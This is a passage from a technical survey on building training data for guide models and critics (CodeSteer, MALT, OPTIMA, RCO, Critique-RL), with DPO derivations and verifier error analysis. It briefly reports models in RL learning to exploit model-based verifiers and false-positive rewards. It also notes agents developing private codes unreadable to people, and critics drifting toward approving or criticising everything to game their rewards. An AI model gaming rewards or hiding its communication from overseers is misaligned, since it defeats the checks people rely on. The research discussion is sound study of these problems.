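The prompted guide's results fit the explanation well. Its performance fell nearly three times as much on planning as on execution without the self-answer checker, and about equally on both without the symbolic checker. The trained guide's results are less clear, because its performance fell most on planning whichever checker was missing. The Reversi results also go against the explanation, because the trained system's success fell from 52% to 24% without the self-answer checker, even though the test has to replay every move. Perhaps a second program helps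 even then, because agreement between two programs is better evidence than the result of one.

Results on single tasks are noisier. Without the symbolic checker, the trained system fell from 93% to 62% in the game of 24, but the prompted guide rose from 37% to 41%. In Combinatorial Calculation, nearly the same puzzle, the prompted guide rose from 45% to 60% without the checker. With 100 questions per task, a few such reversals could be chance. They could also mean that GPT-4o guides worse when given the checker's score on these puzzles, and that the small model learned to use the score better.

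The robot-planning experiments of Chen and colleagues offer a second comparison, this one without any training. Over seven tasks, GPT-4o solved an average of 52.3% of the problems with both checkers, 41.3% without the symbolic checker and 42.7% without the self-answer checker. Each checker helped on every task, but nearly half of the average gain came from Shape Formation, where a robot arranges boxes in circles or triangles around fixed bowls. Success on that task fell from 41.4% to 7.1% without the symbolic checker and to 10.0% without the self-answer checker. If that task is excluded, removing the symbolic checker lowers the average by about 7 points instead of 11, and removing the self-answer checker lowers it by about 6 instead of 10. Each task had only 140 test problems, so the agreement across tasks is better evidence than any single figure.

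### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* defines the two error rates as

$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right}).$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports verifier errors on 500 mathematics problems answered by a seven-billion-parameter model. A rule-based verifier rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. For example, the rule-based verifier rejected 0.028672 when the reference answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. The judge accepted a malformed response that had miscopied the sum in the problem.

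The paper reports these errors as shares of all 500 answers, which understates the judge's error rates. The judge rejected 81 right answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong. It accepted 168 of those, so its $\rho^+$ was at least 40%. By the same reasoning, at most 332 answers were right, and its $\rho^-$ was at least 24%.

The rule-based verifier's clean record also calls for some caution. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which generates test cases to find faults in verifiers, warns that a measured rate of zero applies only to the cases tried. If 0.6% of all answers were false positives, a sample of 500 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The paper treats false positives as the more dangerous error because they reward a model for answers that don't solve the task. A model in training can find such answers without seeing the verifier's code.

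*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports better results for model-based verifiers. In its tests on fixed sets of answers, they were more accurate than rules, which often rejected right answers, especially from stronger models. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since "model-based" covers anything from a general chatbot with a short prompt to a model trained to verify answers. But the advantage didn't fully carry over to RL, where the models being trained learned to exploit the model-based verifiers. The paper recommends using rules where they rarely accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and combining rules with a model elsewhere.

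One such combination has a model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This would rescue 0.028672. But the rules also reject nearly all wrong answers, so the model rechecks those too. If the rules accept no wrong answers, the combination has exactly the model's false positive rate, which is at least 40% for the judge above. The combination therefore works only if the model is strict.

It's less clear which kind of error does more harm in training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on short programming exercises using rewards from model-based verifiers, and measured the results with real unit tests. A verifier that accepted nearly all the correct programs could still provide poor rewards. The paper does not conclude that false positives are worse, because its runs don't separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

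### What the errors do to the training data

For a fixed set of demonstrations, the direct effect is easy to calculate. If a share $a$ of the demonstrator's final answers is right, the share of wrong answers among those that pass the filter is

$$w = \frac{(1-a)\,\rho^+}{(1-a)\,\rho^+ + a\,(1-\rho^-)}.$$

The values of $a$ in the table are the success rates with GPT-4o as both guide and task model. The error rates are assumptions, because none have been published for CodeSteer's outcome check. The last column uses the lowest error rates that the language-model judge could have had.

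| Task | Right before filtering | Wrong after filtering, $\rho^+ = 1\%$, $\rho^- = 0$ | Wrong after filtering, $\rho^+ = 5\%$, $\rho^- = 0$ | Wrong after filtering, $\rho^+ = 40\%$, $\rho^- = 24\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Game of 24 | 37% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| String Synthesis | 20% | 4% | 17% | 68% |

A verifier that is harmless on an easy task can ruin the data for a hard one. Collecting many demonstrations of a hard task takes more attempts, and each attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. In preference data, a false positive can also reverse a pair, so that training favours the worse guidance.

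False negatives, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, mostly waste calls to the task model, since the researchers can generate another trajectory. They do more damage if they fall mainly on one kind of answer. For example, a program will often print 0.028672 where written reasoning ends in 448/15625, so a check that accepts only fractions would discard more of the correct solutions that used code than of those that used text. A guide model trained on the rest would learn to prefer text because of how the answers were formatted, which has nothing to do with solving the problem.

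Mistakes by the self-answer checker also enter the data through its reports, which are part of the history that the guide model reads. If the checker approves a wrong answer, the guide usually stops, the answer fails the outcome check, and the trajectory is discarded. If it rejects a right answer, the guide asks for another attempt, and the trajectory is kept if that attempt is right. The demonstrations therefore contain many of the checker's wrong rejections but few of its wrong approvals. A guide model trained on them has almost no examples of questioning a "Correct" report, although in use it has no outcome check to catch a wrong one.

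Anyone who builds such a data set could easily find out how serious this problem is. Each trajectory already contains the self-answer checker's reports, and a program can apply the outcome check to the answer in every round. Comparing the two would give the self-answer checker's error rates for each task.

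## How are preference pairs built when the effect of guidance shows only rounds later?

To build a pair for DPO, researchers have to know which of two pieces of guidance is better. An outcome check can't show this directly, because it grades the task model's answers, not the guide model's messages. In the example with nine blocks, the advice to use a real search algorithm got GPT-4o to search instead of guess, which contributed to the later program whose answer the guide accepted. But GPT-4o's first search program timed out, so the advice would look bad if judged by that reply alone.

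Judging every message by the final answer can lead to the opposite mistake, which is giving bad advice credit. In text → code → return, the final answer is correct, so the advice to start with text would count as good. This is the credit assignment problem of how to divide one final result among the decisions that led to it. CodeSteer handles it by trying several messages at the same point, continuing from each to the end, and comparing the average results.

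### CodeSteer's tree of guidance

Chen and colleagues arrange the exchanges about a question as a tree. Each node is one piece of guidance, and its children are alternative next messages after GPT-4o has replied. A node has two or three children, and a branch ends when the guide model finalises or reaches the limit of five rounds. If every branch ran to the limit, a tree with two children per node would contain 62 messages and one with three would contain 363, so wider trees require generating many more messages.

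A node at round $i$ gets the score

$$
\mathrm{Score}_i =
\begin{cases}
15 - i & \text{if the exchange ends here with a correct answer,}\\
-i & \text{if it ends here with a wrong answer,}\\
\dfrac{1}{|C(i)|}\displaystyle\sum_{j \in C(i)} \mathrm{Score}_j & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $C(i)$ is the set of the node's children. Finalising takes up a round, so the earliest possible ending is round 2. Correct endings therefore score between 10 and 13, and wrong ones between −5 and −2. Two siblings become a preference pair if their scores differ by more than 2 and, as a guard against reward hacking, at least one score is positive.

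Suppose the guide model has two candidate opening messages, A and B. In one child of A, the guide accepts a correct answer from GPT-4o in round 2, which scores 13. In the other, it asks for another attempt, and all branches end correctly in round 3, which scores 12. The mean for A is 12.5. In one child of B, the guide accepts a wrong answer in round 2, which scores −2. In the other, it continues, and all branches end correctly in round 4, which scores 11. The mean for B is 4.5.

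| Siblings | Scores | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings A and B | 12.5 and 4.5 | 8 | Pair that favours A |
| After A: accept the correct answer, or try again | 13 and 12 | 1 | No pair |
| After B: accept the wrong answer, or try again | −2 and 11 | 13 | Pair that favours trying again |

Opening B led to a correct answer in one branch, so the SFT filter would have kept that trajectory and trained the guide model to imitate B. The tree shows that A works more reliably, and it separates the decision to open with B from the decision to stop after it. DPO uses only the direction of each preference, so the pair with a gap of 13 counts no more than the pair with a gap of 8.

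### What a saved round is worth

Every ending contributes $-i$, plus 15 if the answer is correct. Averaging up the tree therefore gives any node the score

$$\mathrm{Score} = 15\,p - \bar{n},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct endings below the node and $\bar{n}$ is the average round in which they occur, both weighted by the branching. One extra round costs as much as a drop of 1/15, or about 6.7 percentage points, in the chance of success. By this measure, a guide that is 80% sure of the current answer should ask for another attempt only if that would raise its chances above roughly 87%.

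Chen and colleagues intend the round term to train the guide model to reach correct answers in as few rounds as possible, but the minimum gap removes most of this effect. A correct ending in round 2 scores 13 and one in round 4 scores 11. The rule requires a difference of more than 2, so they don't form a pair. Among single correct endings, only those in rounds 2 and 5 differ by enough to form one. In the example above, trying again added only one round, so the guide model doesn't learn to accept a correct answer at once. It does learn to stop when further attempts tend to make a correct answer wrong, because $p$ then falls as well.

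With the finished CodeSteer system, GPT-4o uses an average of 4,693 tokens per question, compared with 566 when it receives only the question. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the CodeSteer tokens to exchanges that ultimately fail, and saving rounds on successful questions would not reduce those tokens. They don't report token use before DPO, so it's unclear whether the preference pairs made exchanges shorter or longer.

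### Where the candidate messages come from

Siblings are useful only if they differ, but a guide model fresh from SFT tends to write much the same message each time. Chen and colleagues therefore query three versions of the model, saved after 6, 8 and 10 passes through the SFT data. They also sample at a temperature of 1.5, which makes the next-token probabilities more even, so a choice between two tokens at 90% and 10% becomes one at about 81% and 19%.

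This variety also makes the scores of opening messages less reliable. An opening message's score depends on the messages that follow it in the tree, and these also come from the three checkpoints at high temperature. A good opening can therefore score badly because the later guidance was poor. This matters most for advice that helps only if the guide follows it up well, such as asking for an ambitious search program that will need debugging.

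The 5,480 pairs cover the 28 training tasks, averaging 196 per task. The game of 24 has the most, 320, and school geometry the fewest, 115. A task that the system nearly always solves or nearly always fails takes many more questions to produce the same number of pairs as one it solves about half the time, because two siblings rarely get different results. If each sibling ends correctly with probability $p$, their results differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% at $p = 0.5$ but only 4% at $p = 0.98$.

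### Why both messages need the same history

Siblings have another advantage besides fairness: they share a history, so the normalising term $Z(s)$ in the derivation of DPO cancels. If the better message follows history $s^+$ and the worse one follows a different history $s^-$, the difference between their rewards is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(g^+\mid s^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g^+\mid s^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(g^-\mid s^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g^-\mid s^-)} + \beta\big[\log Z(s^+) - \log Z(s^-)\big].$$

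The bracket remains, and the DPO loss has no term for it.

The leftover measures how much easier one situation was than the other. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference guide succeeds 80% of the time from $s^+$ and 10% of the time from $s^-$. The leftover is then about 0.21, or about a fifth of the difference in reward between success and failure. Training would credit this amount to the wording of $g^+$, even though it came from a history in which GPT-4o was already close to the answer.

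Comparing two whole trajectories doesn't avoid the problem. Each round adds its own $\log Z$ term, and the terms stop matching as soon as the two histories diverge.

In *Matryoshka*, Li and colleagues describe a pairing method that runs up to $T$ rounds on a question, repeats the whole exchange $K$ times, and pools all the guidance with the verdict on each piece. It then draws a positive and a negative message from the pool. A failed opening message can therefore be paired with a successful message from round 3, which the guide wrote after seeing two failures. The DPO loss still conditions both messages on the question alone.

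Whether such a pair is valid depends on what the task model receives. If it gets only the question and the latest guidance, earlier rounds don't affect how well a message works, so both messages can be compared as responses to the question. If it also sees its earlier attempts, the message from round 3 gets credit for what those attempts contributed. Even a valid pair can teach the guide model to write odd guidance. For example, "fix the loop that never ends" may have worked in round 3, but the guide model would learn to write it in round 1, before any loop exists.

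Li and colleagues mostly avoid the problem in their experiments because the guide model gives guidance only at the start. In ALFWorld, it writes a plan for a household task and GPT-3.5 carries it out. When something goes wrong, GPT-3.5 revises its own actions, up to six times. The researchers ran each of 8,810 training tasks eight times and paired plans from successful runs with plans from failed ones, which gave 4,844 pairs. Both plans in a pair respond to the same task description, so the condition holds.

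For personalised answers, where the guidance is a summary of the user's past behaviour, they sampled ten summaries per question and made at most two pairs from them. If none of the ten worked, GPT-4o wrote five more to provide a positive example. These pairs are sound too, but neither experiment trains the guide model to respond to a failure in a later round, the skill CodeSteer's tree is meant to teach.

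### A version of DPO for several rounds

A theorem from *Agent Q* (2024), by Putta, Mills and colleagues, shows how to keep DPO valid over several steps. Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, adapted it to a team of language models. The idea is to compare single messages after the same history $h$, but to score each by its expected final result, $Q(h, a)$. This value already includes everything that happens in later rounds. If message $a^w$ wins against $a^l$ with a probability that depends on the difference in value,

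$$P(a^w \succ a^l \mid h) = \sigma\big(Q(h,a^w) - Q(h,a^l)\big),$$

then the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\big(Q(h,a)/\beta\big).$$

The normalising term depends only on $h$, so it cancels within every pair. With labels of 1 for good messages and 0 for bad ones, the formula multiplies the odds of a good message against a bad one by $e^{1/\beta}$. Motwani and colleagues use $\beta = 0.2$, which makes that factor about 148.

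Two of the theorem's assumptions don't match how researchers build pairs. It assumes that a good message beats a bad one with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, but in practice the message with the better label always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the odds in favour of that message grow, so the strength of the final preference depends on when training stops. The theorem also requires the true $Q$, while a tree only estimates it from later messages by the models that generated the data. If those models improve, a message that used to lead to poor results may become the best choice.

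CodeSteer's scores fit the same scheme. The tree score is an estimate of $Q$ with a small penalty for each round, and siblings share a history because they branch from the same node. Chen and colleagues give no such derivation and use the standard DPO loss, but the way they choose pairs meets the theorem's main condition.

### Good and bad labels in MALT

Motwani and colleagues split the work on a question among three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticises it, and a refiner writes the final answer. The verifier is the closest to a guide model, since its output is advice that another model uses. For each training question, they sampled three drafts, three critiques of each draft and three refinements for each critique, giving 27 trajectories.

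A refinement has a value of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A critique's value is the average over its three refinements, and a draft's value is the average over the nine refinements below it. Messages with a value above 0.5 count as good and the rest as bad. Each pair combines a good and a bad message with the same parent, such as two critiques of the same draft. This gave between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled pairs per model and benchmark.

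Motwani and colleagues' fixed cut-off discards different comparisons from CodeSteer's minimum gap. Suppose that three critiques of a draft lead to three, two and one correct refinements. The first two critiques both count as good, so they form no pair. On a hard question, where one critique leads to one correct refinement and another to none, both count as bad and again form no pair. CodeSteer's rule would keep that second pair, because the gap of 5 points is well above its threshold. The cut-off therefore concentrates the data on questions of medium difficulty.

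Motwani and colleagues justify their cut-off of 0.5 as a compromise, because a lower one would let in messages that usually fail and a higher one would leave less data. All their trajectories have three steps, so their score needs no term for length.

### Tree search in Optima

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, trained pairs of agents to communicate in fewer words. In some tasks each agent holds half of the evidence for a question, and in others one agent solves a problem while the other criticises. The reward for a conversation $\tau$ combines three terms:

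$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda_{\text{token}} R_{\text{token}}(\tau) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{loss}}}{R_{\text{loss}}(\tau)}.$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the quality of the answer. $R_{\text{token}}$ is the length of the conversation divided by that of the longest one sampled for the same question. $R_{\text{loss}}$ is high if the original, untrained model gives any turn a very low probability, so this term discourages private codes that people can't read.

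Chen, Yuan and colleagues expand only some branches of the tree. They skip turns in the last two levels, where a new branch could change little, and turns that closely resemble ones they have already expanded. They then take the ten remaining turns with the highest rewards, pick one at random, favouring higher rewards, and continue the conversation from there in three different ways. Repeating this eight times gives 24 conversations per question. Each turn's score is the average of its children's scores, as in CodeSteer.

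Chen, Yuan and colleagues pair two turns only if the turns share an ancestor in the conversation, the better one scores above 0.4 (0.45 on one task), and their scores differ by more than 0.2. They then rank the pairs by the better turn's score and keep the top half. They use the shared part of the conversation as the prompt, which is valid if both turns directly follow it. If the turns share only a more distant ancestor, the prompt omits a message that at least one of them was answering.

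Ranking pairs by the better turn's score rather than by the gap favours questions that the agents can answer well and briefly, and removes pairs that come from hard questions, where even the better turn scores modestly. The length term also has much more influence than CodeSteer's penalty for rounds. On most tasks $\lambda_{\text{token}}$ is 0.6, so a conversation that uses over a third fewer tokens than the longest one exceeds the minimum gap on length alone.

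| | CodeSteer | MALT | OPTIMA | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Two or three messages per node | Three outputs per node, three levels | Selective search, 24 conversations | Repeated runs per question |
| Score of a message | Mean over children, minus a charge for rounds | Share of correct final answers | Mean over children, minus a charge for tokens | Verdict on the answer it led to |
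| Condition for a pair | Gap above 2, one score positive | One above 0.5, one not | Floor, gap above 0.2, top half | One success, one failure |
| Same history | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both turns follow it directly | Only for opening messages |

### How noisy is a mean over two or three branches?

A mediocre message can still lead to two correct endings by chance. If each ending is correct with probability 0.5, the share of correct endings has a standard deviation of 0.35 with two endings and 0.29 with three, or 5.3 and 4.3 points on CodeSteer's scale. The threshold of 2 points is well below both, so it screens out little of this noise.

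The next table shows how this affects the pairs if one message leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and its sibling 50%, and if all endings are independent and fall in the same round.

| Endings below each message | Chance that the siblings form a pair | Pairs that favour the worse message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 27% |
| 3 | 72% | 24% |
| 9 | 62% | 9% |

With two or three endings, about a quarter of the pairs favour the worse message, even though a success rate of 70% rather than 50% is a large difference for a single message to make. Nine endings are much better, partly because the threshold then excludes pairs that differ by one correct ending, which moves the score by only 1.7 points. When both messages have a 50% success rate, three endings still produce a pair 69% of the time, and which message it favours is random.

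Real trees are noisier than the table suggests because the endings below a message are not independent. If GPT-4o replies once to each message, as the structure of the tree implies, every ending below that message starts from the same reply, so an arithmetic slip in that reply lowers all their scores.

Motwani and colleagues offer a formal bound on this kind of error. For $M$ questions and $n$ branches, all estimated values of drafts are within

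$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Mn/\delta)}{2n^2}}$$

of the true values with probability $1-\delta$. For the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, with three branches and $\delta = 5\%$, this gives $\epsilon = 0.87$ on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take 29 branches, or more than 24,000 trajectories per question. The bound also treats the nine refinements below a draft as independent, but they form three groups that each share a critique. If only the three groups count as independent, $\epsilon$ exceeds 1 and the bound no longer limits anything.

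Training can still be useful when the labels on single pairs are weak. Random errors tend to cancel across thousands of pairs, while a pattern that holds in many questions, such as "ask for a search when GPT-4o has typed in a guess", keeps appearing on the preferred side. But if the checkpoints follow up poorly on one type of advice, the tree will undervalue that advice on every question, and those errors won't cancel.

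More branches require more calls to the task model, and those calls might be better used to rerun only the pairs that already look promising, or to try new questions. None of the four projects reports how its results change with the number of branches.

### What the pairs add

DPO raised CodeSteer's average normalised score from 79.1 to 86.4, with a gain of 8.1 on the training tasks and 5.1 on the held-out tasks. Normalisation makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is, because it magnifies changes on tasks where every method does badly. For example, success on String Synthesis rose from 12% to 29%. Those 17 points count as nearly 59 in its normalised score because 29% was the best result of any compared method. The average success rate before normalisation rose by 5.0 points.

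That gain is spread more evenly than the gain from weighting the last two rounds in SFT. Of the 37 tasks, 26 improved, six stayed the same and five got worse by at most 3 points. The plain success rate rose by 4.8 points on the held-out tasks and 5.1 on the training tasks. There were no pairs for the held-out tasks, so the guide model must have learned something more general than which method suits each puzzle.

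Planning tasks gained the most, an average of 8.8 points, compared with 2.1 for execution tasks and 3.1 for reasoning tasks. The largest rises came in puzzles with many constraints, such as filling a grid of letters (from 20% to 45%) and assigning numbers to letters under a set of equations (from 58% to 78%). A program can easily test answers to these puzzles, so a guide that rejects the wrong ones can gain much from further rounds. On navigation questions, GPT-4o scored 98% alone but only 90% with the guide model after SFT. DPO raised this to 99%, so the preference pairs seem to have repaired the damage caused by SFT.

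The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferences. DPO also gave the guide model six more passes of training, on its own messages rather than GPT-4o's. SFT on just the better message from each pair would show how much of the gain comes from the new data and how much from the contrast with a worse message. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

Motwani and colleagues come closer to it, because they also trained all three of their models with SFT on the good messages alone. They tested on MATH, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the three models working in sequence, in one pass or with a majority vote over three passes.

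| Training | GSM8K, one pass / vote | CommonsenseQA, one pass / vote | MATH, one pass / vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.75 / 87.00 | 77.50 / 79.00 | 51.75 / 53.50 |
| SFT on good messages | 80.00 / 86.75 | 75.50 / 76.00 | 52.50 / 53.75 |
| SFT, then DPO for verifier and refiner | 83.50 / 90.50 | 77.50 / 81.50 | 52.25 / 57.25 |

With voting, SFT plus DPO beat SFT alone by 3.5 to 5.5 points. In a single pass, adding DPO gained 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2 on CommonsenseQA but lost slightly on MATH, and the trained system did about as well as the untrained one. The paper's headline gain of 15.66% on MATH is relative and compares the trained system with voting (57.25%) to a single untrained model without voting (49.50%). The gain over three untrained models with the same vote is 3.75 points. The results come from four runs on random subsets of the test questions, with standard deviations of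 roughly 1 to 5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Motwani and colleagues tested what the trained verifier contributes by replacing it with an untrained one while keeping the trained generator and refiner. Accuracy with voting fell by 4.75 points each on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and by 2.75 on MATH. The drop is a fair measure of the value of trained advice in this system, though the refiner had learned to work with critiques and may have been less suited to the untrained verifier's style.

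They left the generator at SFT because DPO didn't help it. On MATH it scored 52.25% after SFT and 51.25% after SFT and DPO. They attribute this to overfitting, because Meta, the developer of Llama, had already trained the model on preferences for similar problems. The one-point drop is within the noise, but a second experiment supports the explanation. The generator based on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which hadn't had that earlier training, reached 68.75% on GSM8K with DPO, compared with 63.50% after SFT and 61.75% untrained. Writing advice for another model is also less familiar than solving school problems, so a guide model may have more to learn from preference pairs than a generator does.

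In ALFWorld, two rounds of DPO enabled the system to solve ten more test tasks, nine after the first round and one after the second, which used fresh pairs. Pairs can also help a guide model that has never been trained to imitate demonstrations. When Li and colleagues applied DPO to personalisation without SFT, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 83.2% in sorting news articles and from 49.6% to 53.5% in tagging films.

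Chen, Yuan and colleagues compared repeated SFT, repeated DPO and alternating between the two, all after the same initial SFT. DPO alone scored lower than SFT alone on five of eight benchmarks but used fewer tokens on six. Alternating gave the best answers on six of the eight. Part of DPO's weakness comes from the scoring rule, which penalises token use. Removing that penalty raised DPO's word-overlap score from 66.1 to 72.9 on a set of questions that required the two agents to combine their evidence, but it also made the conversations five times as long.

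## How is data made for critics, whose advice is judged by the revision it produces?

When the guide model is a critic, the task model answers a question $x$ with a draft $y_0$, the critic reads both and writes a critique $c$, and the task model then writes a revision. The critique's effect shows in the next message, so researchers can score the critique without grading its text or building a deep tree like CodeSteer's. They give the task model several critiques of the same draft and compare the revisions. Because the question, the draft and the task model stay the same, any difference in quality between the revisions must come from the critiques or from chance.

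People find critiques hard to grade. In the human evaluation for *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, three doctoral students compared critiques from different critics and the revisions that followed. Any two students agreed on at most 63% of the critique comparisons, but on at least 73.5% of the revision comparisons.

A critique can read well but require more than the task model can do. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a task model, Qwen3-8B, revise a martial-arts story, once with a critique from a model of its own size and once with one from a 32-billion-parameter model. A language-model judge rated the larger model's critique higher (9.00 out of 10, against 8.33), but gave its revision a much lower score for how well it followed the critique (3.50, against 8.75). The smaller model's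 critique suggested local changes, such as adding a rival. The larger model's critique called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the climax and the dialogue, and the task model managed only fragments of it. Kim and colleagues chose this story to illustrate the problem, but on average over 1,000 writing tasks, the larger critic's advice still led to slightly better revisions, by about 0.09 points out of 10.

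### Critique utility

The method in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* is refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO). It defines the utility of a critique as the probability that a judge prefers the revision to the draft, and estimates it from $M$ revisions:

$$\mathrm{CU}(c \mid y_0, x) = P\big(y \succ y_0 \mid y \sim \pi_c\big) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{PS}(y_j, y_0).$$

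$\pi_c$ is the distribution of the task model's revisions after critique $c$. The preference score $\mathrm{PS}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0 if it prefers the draft and 0.5 for a tie. The training questions cover mathematics, code, chat and summaries. The judge is a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, because chat and summaries have no exact outcome check.

The researchers collected 8,000 drafts from four Llama models. The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the task model wrote five revisions for each critique. The judge compared every revision with its draft in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. That makes ten verdicts per critique and 320,000 for each critic trained.

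DPO would use only the order of the critiques, but RCO also uses the size of the differences. It starts from the same formula for the best possible model, which here reads

$$\log \frac{p^*(c \mid y_0, x)}{p(c \mid y_0, x)} = \frac{\mathrm{CU}(c \mid y_0, x)}{\beta} - \log Z,$$

where $p$ is the critic before training. In DPO the normalising term $Z$ cancels. RCO estimates it as the average of $e^{\mathrm{CU}/\beta}$ over the four critiques, then trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, four critiques of one draft might give these targets:

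| Critique | Verdicts for the revision | Utility | Target for the log ratio | Target change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.35 | × 3.9 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −2.65 | ÷ 14 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −2.65 | ÷ 14 |
| D | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | −6.65 | ÷ 770 |

These targets are very sensitive to chance. If one more of B's five revisions had won both its comparisons instead of losing them, B's utility would be 0.7, and its target relative to C's would rise by a factor of about seven. For a critique with a true utility of 0.5, an estimate from five revisions has a standard error of about 0.22, so two equally useful critiques will often get very different targets. Judging each revision twice doesn't reduce this error, because it adds no new revisions.

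The researchers doubt that four critiques and five revisions are enough, but larger samples would take more compute. They also tried smaller samples, down to two critiques and one revision. The results were slightly but consistently worse, but still better than those of critics trained on direct grades. Weak labels on single critiques evidently add up to a usable signal over thousands of drafts, as they seem to in CodeSteer's trees.

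For direct grading, the same judge compared the critiques themselves, and DPO trained the critic on those preferences. RCO and direct grading used the same number of verdicts. On 2,500 test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, an untrained Llama-3-8B critic had an average utility of 0.758. Direct grading lowered this to 0.729, and RCO raised it to 0.843. Human evaluators preferred the revision based on the RCO critic's advice in 47.5% of cases and the revision based on the directly graded critic's advice in 27%.

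### Rewarding critiques with program tests

For programs, tests can replace the judge. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their critic on critiques written with hints, then trained it further with RL on the same programming problems. The task model wrote four drafts per problem, and the critic wrote eight critiques of each draft. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The critic saw only the problem and the draft, not the test results.

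They first tried a common RL method that trains a second network to predict rewards, but its predictions were unstable. They switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reward $R_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of the eight critiques of a draft lead to a passing program, those two get an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training then makes the two successful critiques more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so that draft doesn't affect the training.

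On CodeContests, one critique from the RL-trained critic raised success from 7.88% to 11.76%, matching the critic with hints. Revision turned correct programs into incorrect ones on 0.85% of the problems, down from 3.03% after SFT.

Although the critic had trained only on single revisions, success rose with more rounds, to 14.18% after two, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. On two other programming benchmarks, where the task model solved more problems on its own, five rounds did about as well as one.

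Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision as a Markov chain, in which the chance that the next answer is right depends only on whether the current one is. If $p_{cc}$ is the chance that a right answer stays right and $p_{cw}$ the chance that a wrong one becomes right, the share of right answers moves towards

$$a^* = \frac{p_{cw}}{1 - p_{cc} + p_{cw}}.$$

Their one-round results on CodeContests give the rates in this table.

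| Critic | Right drafts broken | Wrong drafts repaired | Limit $a^*$ | Measured after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23% | 2.5% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| After SFT | 38% | 3.8% | 9.0% | not reported |
| After RL | 11% | 5.1% | 32% | 16.2% |

The fine-tuned critic repairs more drafts than the untrained one, but it also breaks more, so its limit is lower. For the RL-trained critic, the chain's prediction of 22% after five rounds is too high, probably because the problems still unsolved after the first round are harder. The exchange also stops as soon as the critic declares a program correct, so a mistaken approval is final.

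### Judging and helping

Judging whether a draft is right is a different skill from explaining how to repair a wrong one. RL on revisions greatly improved Xie and colleagues' results, but the critic's F1 score for judging programs rose only from 68.55 to 69.10.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how rewards based on revisions alone affect the two skills. They trained a critic for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K's school mathematics with three such rewards. The first gave 1 for a right revision, and the second subtracted the draft's correctness from the revision's. Both produced an overly cautious critic, which protected right drafts but repaired few wrong ones. These two rewards differ only by a constant for any given draft, so they rank its critiques identically and could be expected to share a fault. The third gave 1 for a repaired draft and only 0.2 for a right draft that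 stayed right. This critic repaired more drafts but also broke more. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong drafts and worse at recognising the other kind.

The task model was right on about 66% of the test questions before any critique. Suppose that the critic can't tell right drafts from wrong ones, and that asking for changes makes 20% of the right drafts wrong and 30% of the wrong drafts right.

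| Reward | Approve every draft | Criticise every draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right revision | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for staying right | 0.13 | 0.21 |

A critic that can't judge does best by approving everything under the first reward and by criticising everything under the second. Learning to judge would earn more reward than either strategy, but that reward is indirect and depends on what the task model happens to write.

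A critic can also learn to judge answers more accurately without producing much better revisions. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error without giving usable advice on how to fix it.

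### Rewarding both skills

Xi and colleagues trained the two skills in sequence. In the first stage, the critic got a reward of 1 if its verdict on the draft matched the outcome check, and the task model wrote no revision. In the second stage, the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}},$$

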